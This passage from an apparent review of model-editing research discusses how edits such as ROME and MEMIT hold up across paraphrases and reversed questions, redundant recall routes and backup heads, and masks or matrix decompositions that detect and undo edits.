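*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) measured the share *a* directly. Diffusion language models fill in masked words anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides. The vector at a subject's name therefore also reflects how the question is worded, so rephrasing changes the key. Across 1,000 ROME-style edits to one such model, LLaDA-8B, paraphrases activated about 0.61 of the change. Questions in the reverse direction activated 0.08, and neighbouring subjects, in a separate test, activated 0.03. The paraphrase figure happens to be close to the 0.6 in the worked example, but a GPT model could have a very different one.

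The researchers then computed each edit from several versions of the same statement, with parts of the relation masked. This raised success on CounterFact paraphrases from 72.1% to 99.2% in Dream-7B, another diffusion model, but only from 53.7% to 67.9% in LLaDA-8B. In LLaDA-8B, paraphrases activated about the same share of the change as before, but the effect on the answer more than doubled. Success therefore depends on both overlap and whether the new value works when the rest of the question is different.

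### Facts written into an n-gram memory

The dependence on wording is easier to see in some recent models, which have a large table of learned vectors for n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens). *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) explains that at each position, the model uses the last few tokens to compute addresses in the table, retrieves the vectors stored there and adds a weighted version of them to the residual stream. A fact written into the table affects the model only where it reads a matching n-gram. In Li's tests, writing a fact changed nothing at any other position.

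Updating the vectors for specific phrases is good for protecting other facts but bad for paraphrases. Suppose an editor wants to change where Alex works and updates the vectors for "of Alex" and "Alex" in "The employer of Alex is". The question "Where does Alex work?" contains "does Alex" instead of "of Alex", so only part of the change applies.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with such a memory, by making 2,000 CounterFact edits one batch after another. One method trained only the table entries that the original prompt used at the last token of the subject. It succeeded on 99.0% of the edited prompts but only 59.1% of the paraphrases. A locate-and-edit method that changed ordinary MLP weights in the same model did slightly better on paraphrases, at 67.1%.

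Before editing, EngramEdit instead asks the model to rephrase each question with different words in front of the subject. It then searches for one change that gives the new answer for every phrasing, and updates the entries for all the n-grams the phrasings use. It changes entries for short or common n-grams less, because many unrelated texts use them too.

| Edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
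|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Memory entries for the original prompt only | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

The test paraphrases were not used for editing, so EngramEdit did more than memorise a list of questions. Most of the gain came from updating more n-grams. Only about 2% of the test paraphrases matched none of the entries updated for their fact, but these accounted for half of the remaining failures.

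As of 2026, an edit can therefore hold up well across paraphrases, at least for short factual questions, if the editor supplies a range of phrasings. This doesn't show that the old fact is gone. EngramEdit leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so if the MLP layers also stored the old answer, they still do.

### Asking for the fact in reverse

Meng and colleagues noted that ROME edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

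Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE to measure this. In one example, the edit makes Paris the capital of England instead of France. The reverse question is "What is the capital of England?", and the desired answer is now Paris. The researchers kept only cases where the unedited model gave the original answer, here London. They also asked reverse questions in yes-or-no form, such as whether the capital of England is Paris. The results for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 were:

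| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.69% | 92.71% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| MEMIT | 97.72% | 92.81% | 0.19% | 28.88% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 91.41% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| New fact and examples in the prompt | 97.99% | 93.45% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

The weight edits barely changed the probability of the original answer to the reverse question. This is consistent with how ROME works, since it attaches the new value to a key for Paris, and the word "Paris" does not appear in "What is the capital of England?" It does appear in the yes-or-no version, which may be why the edits worked better there.

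The result is weaker evidence than it looks that the old answer survives. The answer "London" belongs to a different stored fact, that London is the capital of England, which the edit did not target. Someone who accepts that Paris is England's capital should probably stop believing that London is, but this requires an inference about how many capitals a country has. The evidence is weaker still for the Eiffel Tower, because the Colosseum would remain a correct answer to a question about Roman landmarks even if the tower stood in Rome. The near-zero scores show that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail to make the new fact available when the question is asked in reverse.

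Guo and colleagues got similar results in diffusion models, although these can use words on both sides of a gap. In LLaDA-8B, a forward edit left reverse accuracy at about 22%, the same as with no edit. Accuracy rose to 42% when they also edited the reverse direction, and to 63% when they added several masked versions of the statement. Evidence in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) suggests that even models trained to answer in both directions store the two directions as separate entries.

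Whether an edit carries over to the reverse fact may depend on how the model learned its facts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models on a dataset of related facts. Some of the models learned to represent a relation roughly as a matrix that links subject and object and can be used in either direction. Edits carried over to the reverse fact only in the models with this structure.

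### When the model writes freely

Another problem with the early scores is that the tests gave the models a lot of help. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual tests with ordinary question answering. The researchers used edits to correct a model's wrong answers to questions such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", where the right answer is Horacio Coppola. In Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5% when the model wrote its own answer, although earlier work had typically reported about 96%. ROME, one of the better methods, scored 95.5% on the usual test and 58.5% when the model wrote its own answer. When the researchers rephrased the questions, those scores fell to 74.4% and 41.1%.

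The usual test uses teacher forcing, so it checks each token of an answer after giving the model the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones. It also stops the model after as many tokens as the correct answer has. In the researchers' experiments on Llama-3-8b, the early stop hid more errors than teacher forcing did. With no extra instructions, letting ROME's edited model write its own tokens lowered success only from 98.5% to 96.7%. Under a stricter method of marking, letting it continue until it stopped on its own lowered success from 95.4% to 47.8%.

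Many of these failures don't involve the old answer. The edited models often gave the right name but then kept repeating it or added something false. The drop from 96% to 38.5% shows that the edits were much less useful than reported, but it doesn't measure how often the old fact came back.

Even on the usual CounterFact test, ROME scored only 42–47% on paraphrases across the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, far below the 96–99% that Meng and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models, but they also scored answers differently. Yang and colleagues required the model to produce the words of the new answer, not just to rank it above the old one. An edit can make "Rome" more likely than "Paris" and still leave a third word more likely than either.

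Edited models show further inconsistencies in longer texts. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, asked edited models for two passages, for example one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Champ de Mars, the park next to it. An automatic rater, trained to imitate survey ratings, scored the passages from 1 to 7. In Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME raised agreement with the edit from 2.2 to 5.4 in the passage about the edited subject, but only from 2.0 to 3.5 in the related one. Agreement with other true facts about the edited subject fell from 3.5 to 1.9. A method's scores on short tests did little to predict its scores on these longer ones. Some of the inconsistency may be unavoidable, because it's unclear whether the Champ de Mars should move to Rome with the tower.

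### Editing where the fact does not seem to be

The reason for editing a middle layer also has a problem. Meng and colleagues found that ROME generalised best at about the layers that causal tracing picked out, and they took this as support for their account of where models store facts. But they compared averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also help predict which layer to edit for each fact.

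Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's tracing effect in a layer predicts how well editing that layer works. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect in different layers, edited those layers one at a time with ROME, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

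ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so its failures may have been too rare to predict. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, two forms of finetuning, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the researchers trained the model to give the true answer despite a noisy subject, which is very close to what causal tracing does.

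Hase and colleagues point out that causal tracing is still useful, because it correctly led researchers to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They tested only two fairly small models on short prompts, so larger models could behave differently.

ROME and MEMIT can change facts in GPT-J by editing layers 4 to 9, but causal tracing places many of those facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. This mismatch is hard to explain if each fact is stored in one place. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, and that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They left this hypothesis for others to test. If it is right, an edit at layer 6 could produce "Rome" while later layers still contribute "Paris", perhaps because the network has alternative routes to the same fact.

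## Two routes to Angela Merkel's mother tongue

If many layers could store a fact, as Hase and colleagues suggested, a network might be able to recall it through more than one set of layers. In June 2026, Hochman and colleagues looked for such sets with prompts like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In each of the two models they tested, a second set of layers was enough to produce the right answer for about four facts in five.

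### Freezing and replacing the name

The researchers used two forms of activation patching to find out which layers must process the vectors for "Angela Merkel" before the model can answer "German".

The first, which the researchers call lock, freezes the name at one layer by copying its vectors from that layer into all the layers above. The name then gets no further processing, while the rest of the prompt runs as usual. If they freeze the name too early, the model outputs a generic word such as "The". In their worked example, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which they can freeze the name and still get the answer "German".

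The second operation, isolate, tests a chosen set of layers. The first chosen layer receives the name's initial vectors, and each later one receives the previous chosen layer's output. The layers in between receive vectors saved from a run on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", where the answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the layers in between to process Merkel's name.

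A model with 32 layers has over four billion possible sets, too many to test. The researchers therefore used a greedy search, which makes the largest possible jump at every step:

1. Start from the name's initial vectors and find the highest layer they can enter directly without losing the answer. In the example, a jump to layer 5 gives "English", but a jump to layer 4 gives "German".
2. Start again from the output of layer 4 and find the next highest layer that works, here layer 8.
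3. Continue until the model answers "German" with the name locked at the latest layer.

The search for the first route could not go beyond the layer found with lock, which is layer 9 in the example. To find a second route, the researchers removed this limit and let the search jump as deep as it could.

### What the search found

The researchers ran the search on LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model, each with a one-token answer that the model already got right. The search found a second route for 80.1% of the prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen.

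| | LLaMA, first route | LLaMA, second route | Qwen, first route | Qwen, second route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Routes that must pass information to later words along the way | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |
| Answer survives if only the route's final output is kept | 55.5% | 23.4% | 44.0% | 23.2% |

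A route can have more steps than the number of its final layer, because the lengths count the initial vectors as a step and the layers are numbered from 0. The second routes were longer and ended much deeper in the network. They also made bigger jumps, skipping an average of 6.5 layers in LLaMA and 10.4 in Qwen. Two-thirds of the first routes in LLaMA skipped no layers.

The last two rows show that a route does more than prepare one final vector. In the test behind the last row, the researchers kept the name's vectors from the end of the route and replaced all the earlier ones with vectors for Bill Gates. The network then often failed to give the answer, especially on the second routes. Later words had apparently received information the answer needed from the name at earlier layers.

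The two routes are less separate than routes A and B in the invented example about Paris and Lyon. The researchers counted any set of layers that differed from the first as a second route, so the two can share layers. When they joined the early part of one route to the late part of the other, at least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen. An edit to a shared layer could therefore change both routes, while an edit to a layer on only one of them might leave the other intact.

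### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Researchers had found signs of redundancy before. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The researchers switched off all three by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about other people. To their surprise, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

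Eight other heads, the backup name movers, had compensated for most of the loss. Four of them already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, while the other four behaved somewhat differently. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

McGrath and colleagues disproved this explanation a year later, when they found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout. They named it the hydra effect. Its cause remained unclear, since nobody removes layers from a model in ordinary use, and protection against such damage seems to waste parameters. They conjectured that training itself might occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that still work without it.

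Someone looking for places to edit could easily miss backups by testing one component at a time, because a backup matters only once another component is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much damage removing each one alone caused. A backup name mover ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When heads were ranked instead by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed, the figure rose to 94%.

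Some apparent backups are counterweights, though, which were already active before the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also tested for these in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. The researchers weakened an important signal in steps and measured how other units responded. A backup that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Most units instead changed along a straight line:

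contribution = baseline + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 in the intact model to 0 when it is gone, and γ is a fixed number for each unit. Suppose a unit has a baseline of 1 and a γ of −3. It lowers the right answer's score by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 when the signal is gone. An ablation study would record this as a rescue, although the unit follows the same rule throughout. Of 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative γ.

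Both kinds of response can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from the small model Pythia-410M. These heads fetch information from earlier in the prompt. The backup heads then contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it. The backup heads' increased contribution looks like a second route to the answer, but the loss of suppression only removes an obstacle for whatever signal remains.

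### Separate neurons for one fact

The work on backup heads mostly concerns how information reaches the end of a prompt. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked instead at individual neurons, the units inside MLP sublayers, that support a fact such as Dodoma being the capital of Tanzania. In their example with ten such neurons, switching off neurons 1 and 2 has little effect, as does switching off neurons 3, 4 and 5, but switching off all five makes the model lose the fact.

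They called these degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different parts that can do the same job. Each set may also support other facts, so the sets are not simply spare copies. They found these neurons in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in multilingual models, so the duplication does not just come from learning a fact once in each language. To keep the search manageable, they looked only for pairs of neurons in which either one was enough for the model to recall the fact.

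A follow-up by Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, allowed sets of any size. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's sets lowered the probability of the answer by about 9% on average, while suppressing all the sets the researchers found lowered it by about 56%. This is fairly direct evidence that separate parts of a network can support one fact. But nearly half of the probability remained, so the answer must have had other support too. The method also kept only sets that could each express the fact, so the result doesn't show how much of a model's knowledge is supported this way.

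### Circuits that change with the wording

If a network has several routes to an answer, the wording of the question may affect which one it uses. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) traced circuits for single prompts in GPT-2 small, using the same name-completion task as Wang and colleagues. Each circuit consisted of 500 of the model's 32,491 connections between heads and MLP sublayers. For one prompt, they compared seven circuits: one from the prompt itself, five from variants of it, and one averaged over 1,000 prompts. Only 66 connections appeared in all seven.

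Across a larger sample, the average overlap between two circuits was about 0.3, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 500 connections with this overlap would share about 230. That is less than half of each circuit, but far more than the eight or so that two random sets of that size would share.

This is weaker evidence about rephrased questions than it seems, because the variants were other sentences of the same type, with different names, places and objects, rather than the same question in new words. Some of the differences also came from measurement error. A circuit traced from a variant sometimes reproduced the model's answer to the original prompt better than the original prompt's own circuit did, which Wu and Barez attribute partly to noise in the scores they used to choose connections.

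As a control, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits for tasks in which a model rates a text, then reworded the instruction and traced them again. In one case, the old and new circuits overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the original data overlapped by 65–70%, so rewording made no more difference than drawing a new sample. Renaming the labels in the prompt, such as the headings for the texts to compare, reduced the overlap by a further 10–25 percentage points.

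Other changes to a prompt do seem to alter the mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and tested whether a circuit found on one variant could also handle the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits could handle the other variant, and in some pairs neither could. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* found that a change of task can also shift which parameters support a fact. An edit tested on one prompt could therefore miss connections that matter for another, but a low overlap between two circuits does not prove that it will.

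### Why an edit can work away from the fact

Hochman and colleagues use their routes to explain why the best layer to edit is often not the layer where tracing locates a fact. A name has to pass through several layers before the model can answer, and the route needs each of them, so an edit can succeed by changing any one. Suppose the route for Merkel runs through layers 4 and 8, and layer 8 supplies the fact that she speaks German. An edit to layer 4 changes what layer 8 receives, so it can change the answer even though the fact is in layer 8.

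This is plausible, but the researchers made no edits to test it. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that ROME worked in almost every layer of GPT-J. If edits succeed by changing a necessary step, they should work less well in layers that the route skips. A strong edit might instead add so much support for the new answer that it succeeds in almost any layer, whether or not the model needed that layer to recall the old answer. Changing a necessary step could stop the model from retrieving "German" along that route, while outweighing "German" would leave that retrieval intact. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could trace the route for each fact, then compare edits to layers on the route with edits to layers it skips.

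### Whether the model uses the second route

Hochman and colleagues point out that the search gives only a lower bound on the number of routes. A greedy search can miss combinations that begin with a smaller jump, and the researchers used only two ceilings, the layer found with lock and the top of the network. The hybrids show that more routes exist than the two they searched for.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a condition under which different circuits produce the same answer. Suppose "German" leads every other token by at least γ, and replacing one set of connections with another changes each token's score by at most δ. The lead can shrink by at most 2δ, so "German" still ranks first if δ is less than γ/2. For example, with a lead of 3 points, two sets whose scores for each token differ by no more than 1 point give the same answer. The theorem assumes that two such sets exist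 and share few connections, so it doesn't show how often models contain them.

Different circuits can also work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models as they copied sequences of tokens. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and even between repeated searches on the same kind of data. But circuits found on one kind of token generally worked on the others too, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of their performance. The researchers concluded that the search was picking different versions of one mechanism. Their tests could detect real differences, since they did so in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

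Hochman and colleagues' second routes are unlikely to be just this kind of variation, since they end about ten layers deeper than the first routes. But their exact location depends on the method. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers replaced the Bill Gates vectors fed into the skipped layers with Merkel's own vectors from the preceding step of the route. The second routes stayed about the same length, but their average final layer moved from 13.9 to 17.7 in LLaMA and from 18.1 to 20.9 in Qwen. The researchers suspect that the conflicting information about Gates had made the model compute the answer earlier.

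Two routes through the name may also lead to the same stored fact. Isolate and lock control only the name's vectors, while every layer still processes the final word of the prompt. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Parameters to Answers* that an internal state can affect an answer either by carrying the knowledge or by directing later layers to it. In questions about which continent a country is in, they altered the part of Qwen-2.5-3B's internal state that specified the country. This changed the continent information that formed in later layers, although results in Llama and Gemma were less consistent. Similarly, both routes for Merkel might end in a vector that helps later layers find "German". An edit to those later layers could then change the answer on both routes.

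The most important limit is that a route can work under intervention without contributing to ordinary answers. Hochman and colleagues found the second routes, which run through deeper layers, by replacing Merkel with Gates in the early layers that normally process the name. They say these routes may be unused remnants of training. Even an unused route could matter if an edit or an unusual question disrupted the first one, but an edit usually puts a new answer into a route instead of shutting it down. If someone edited the early layers so that Merkel's mother tongue became French, the deeper layers might still add "German", or they might build on "French". Hochman and colleagues tested only unedited models, so their results are compatible with both outcomes.

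## Whether replacing radium with krypton erases the old fact or suppresses it

After an edit with ROME or MEMIT, a language model may complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) set a small share of the edited weights to zero, which usually made the old answer more likely than the new one again. They concluded that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. The experiment is good evidence that these edits are easy to undo, but weaker evidence that the old answer remains in a route the edit did not touch, because undoing an edit can also restore a fact that had only one route.

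### One mask for thousands of edits

The mask is a grid of ones and zeros, with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix. A one keeps the weight, and a zero sets it to zero rather than restoring its value from before the edit.

To train the mask for ROME, the researchers made 3,000 separate edits to CounterFact facts from ten relations, each producing its own version of the edited matrix. For each fact, they loaded that version, applied the mask and adjusted only the mask. Because all the edits share one mask, it cannot hold a separate correction for each fact, and it can reverse many edits only if they depend on some of the same weights.

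Training minimises a loss with three aims:

- **Restore the old answer.** The log-probability of "radium" should exceed that of "krypton" by at least 3, which makes radium about 20 times as likely.
- **Remove few weights.** A penalty applies if the mask removes more than 10% of the matrix.
- **Keep other behaviour.** The masked model's output probabilities should stay close to those of the original model. KL divergence measures the difference and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

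In symbols, with β setting the weight of the last aim,

loss = β × KL + max(0, share removed − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − [log P(radium) − log P(krypton)]).

Suppose the masked model gives radium a probability of 0.6 and krypton 0.2. The difference in log-probability is about 1.1, so the last term adds 1.9 to the loss. If krypton's probability falls to 0.02 while radium's stays at 0.6, the difference is about 3.4 and the term adds nothing.

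### How many edits the mask reversed

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 1.7% of cases after ROME and 7.2% after MEMIT. The next table shows the results with the mask. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more probable than the new one. In the last column, the test is instead whether the masked model's top prediction matches the original model's.

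| Method and model | Weights removed from one layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Unseen edits, same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

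The results for unseen edits matter most because the mask could not have learned anything specific to those facts. On Qwen2.5, these results were well below those for the training edits, so some of what that mask learned was specific to its training edits. When tested on ten relations absent from training, the ROME masks reversed 77% of the edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

With MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once across several layers, trained the mask on the last of those layers, and tested it on a different batch of 1,000. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 4.5% of that layer's weights, which was only 0.9% of all the weights MEMIT had edited.

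A reversal rate of 82% may be close to the maximum for GPT-2 XL. When Meng and colleagues tested the unedited model on CounterFact, it preferred the true answer to the false one only about 78% of the time. The two studies used different samples, but a perfect reversal would probably not have scored 100% in either.

The mask also repaired some of the damage ROME had done to GPT-2 XL. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, went from 17.8 to 44.5 after editing and fell to 25.7 with the mask. MEMIT had caused little damage, and the mask made perplexity slightly worse after MEMIT edits.

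### An oversized signal

Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to study how the edits work. This technique converts a vector from inside the network directly into scores for words, as if no further layers followed. It let them estimate how much each sublayer adds to an answer's score.

After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP sublayer contributed 4.55 to the answer's score, compared with 0.13 in the original model. Attention sublayers in the following layers also contributed much more than usual. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer changed only modestly, but attention contributions jumped in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these jumps in both models.

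The researchers therefore proposed that the edit writes an oversized signal into the residual stream, and later attention layers pass it on so strongly that it outweighs the old answer. They call this overattention. Later MLP sublayers behave much as before and, in the researchers' view, still encode the old fact. This would explain how editing one layer can succeed even if the network has the redundancy that the hydra effect suggests.

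In GPT-2 XL, the average probability was 0.045 for old answers before ROME edits and 0.87 for new answers afterwards, but ROME deliberately searches for a value that makes the new answer likely. In LLaMA-3.2, the same comparison gave 0.000025 and 0.0002. Despite this eightfold increase, the new answer was still very improbable by this measure, which fits poorly with the idea of an overwhelming signal.

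The claim that later MLP sublayers still carry the old fact is also less certain than it sounds. Holmov and colleagues base it on finding that these sublayers contribute similarly to edited and original facts. But if a sublayer adds as much to krypton after the edit as it added to radium before, it may have switched to the new answer. Showing that it still carries the old fact would require measuring what it adds to radium in the edited model. Holmov and colleagues did plot this for MEMIT. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layers themselves added more to the old answer after the edit than before, so the edit had not removed their support for it. But radium and krypton are both elements, and an edit that raises the scores of elements in general would have the same effect.

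The word "overattention" may also be misleading, because an attention head's contribution depends both on how much it attends to a word and on the vector it reads from that word. Suppose a head gives "Curie" 30% of its attention, and an edit increases that vector's support for krypton from 1 to 10. The head's contribution to krypton rises from 0.3 to 3, although its attention has not changed.

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured attention directly and found that editing changes it. The researchers edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, then asked about unrelated properties, such as the tower's colour. Before editing, the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the edited one on 80% of these questions. After ROME edits, it did so on only 12%. The more an edit shifted attention, the more probable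 the wrong answer tended to be (a correlation of 0.62 on these questions). When the researchers copied the original attention patterns into ten consecutive layers of the edited model, the wrong answer became much less likely.

They then added a penalty during editing that kept the most affected heads close to their original attention patterns. This greatly reduced the errors on other questions but lowered the edits' success by only 0.19%. Excessive attention in those heads therefore seems to be mostly a side effect of the edits. But the penalty covered only some heads, so the edits may still have depended on the others. An oversized signal could also make an edit succeed without changing attention.

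### Editing while the mask is active

Holmov and colleagues offer another argument that edits need this mechanism. When they kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They infer that ROME cannot bypass the blocked weights.

The result shows that the masked weights matter to ROME in its usual form, but not that every successful edit must use them. ROME changes one matrix by a fixed formula that relies on every entry, so if the mask deletes some entries, the matrix no longer turns the subject's key into the intended value. An editing method designed with the mask in mind might still succeed by changing the remaining 90% of the matrix, or another layer. The researchers compared masked editing with ordinary editing, but not with editing under a random mask of the same size, which would have shown how much of the fall came from missing weights in general.

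### Cancelling the edit or uncovering another route

The main difficulty with the conclusion is that ROME keeps the old weights and adds a rank-one matrix to them. Anything that cancels enough of that matrix will bring back the old answer, even in a network with no other route to the fact.

Suppose a network has only one route to Marie Curie's discovery. Before the edit, the route gives radium 3 points and krypton 0. The edit subtracts 3 from radium and adds 5 to krypton. If a mask then cancels 70% of the change, radium wins again:

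| One route only | Radium | Krypton | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 3 | 0 | Radium |
| After the edit | 0 | 5 | Krypton |
| After cancelling 70% of the edit | 2.1 | 1.5 | Radium |

By the definitions used here, this edit overwrote the fact, because the only route for recalling it no longer carried radium. The old answer can be recovered only by subtracting what the edit added.

The real mask is more complicated than this. Only 18% of the weights it removed in GPT-2 XL were among those that ROME had changed most, and the average change at the masked positions was about a tenth of the average for the whole matrix. The mask sets weights to zero, so it also removes some of the original model's weights, which may itself work against the new answer. But a mask shared by thousands of edits cannot supply the word "radium", so that information must be either in the original weights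 that remain in the edited matrix or in another part of the network.

Some of the researchers' control experiments help to separate these possibilities. Setting to zero the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most reversed over 90% of edits, but this may simply have cancelled the edit. The researchers also set to zero the largest weights in the edited matrix, regardless of how much the edit had changed them. These made up about 40% of the matrix in GPT-2 XL and 50% in LLaMA-3.2, and zeroing them worked far better than restoring their original values. If the old answer had depended mainly on those original values, restoring them should have worked at least as well. This suggests that other parts of the network support the old answer, as one would expect from Hochman and colleagues' second routes. But the measure only compares the old answer with the new one, so a model that has lost half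 of a matrix could rank radium above krypton and still produce neither.

A more direct test would be to switch off the edited sublayer and see whether the model still writes "radium". If the model still gave the original answer for most facts tested this way, it would have to have another route to them. Otherwise, the facts might still depend on the original weights in that sublayer.

### Finding and undoing edits from the weights

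*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem of cancellation more clearly because its method removes the added matrix almost directly. In its setup, a defender has the edited model but doesn't know the original weights or which fact someone changed.

To reverse an edit, they used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. A ROME edit is itself rank-one and usually large, so it should appear near the top of the list. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component was almost parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Removing that one component brought back the original model's next word for 87% of edits. Removing more gave these results:

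| ROME edits | Components removed | Original next word returned | Edited answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

For about 18% of the edits in GPT-J, the model gave neither the original word nor the edited answer, so removing an edit does not guarantee that the old output returns. Similarly, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes an edit that changed an answer from Paris to Philadelphia. When later finetuning erased the edit, the model answered London.

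The next word the unedited model predicts often doesn't state a fact. In one example from Youssef and colleagues, the unedited GPT-2 XL continues "Concha Espina passed away at" with "the age of 84", and the model after reversal continues it with "the age of 87". Both continuations begin with "the", so a test that compares only the next word counts the reversal as a success. The last column in the table of mask results has the same problem. GPT-2 XL gave the correct old answers an average probability of only 0.045 before editing, so its top prediction must often have been something else.

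Youssef and colleagues could also identify the new answer from an edited matrix without seeing any question about it. They trained one layer of the model on 600 edited matrices, using a fixed meaningless input, until the model produced the answer each edit had installed. On new ROME edits, this worked 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 91% in Qwen2.5. To tell whether a matrix had been edited, they removed its largest components step by step and observed how the model continued 100 unrelated passages. In GPT-J, the continuations took 2.5 different forms on average with edited weights and 1.4 with unedited ones. A ROME edit therefore leaves clear traces of the new answer, but these give little evidence of where the old one might be.

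In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) partly succeeded in reversing some edits while keeping others, which should be impossible if all edits depended on one shared mechanism and nothing else. They made 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and tried to reverse 50. Of the targeted facts, 96% returned to the original prediction, while 74% of the others kept their edited one. Removing the largest components outright had reversed about as many of the targeted facts but preserved only 21% of the other edits. The selective method did worse with MEMIT edits to LLaMA-3, reversing 59% and preserving 55%. Edits probably share some weights that make them strong and use others to encode their particular answers.

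### AlphaEdit, learned editors and finetuning

Holmov and colleagues tested only ROME and MEMIT, not AlphaEdit, finetuning, or learned editors such as MEND, in which a second network predicts how the weights should change. Other researchers have since tested some of the omitted methods.

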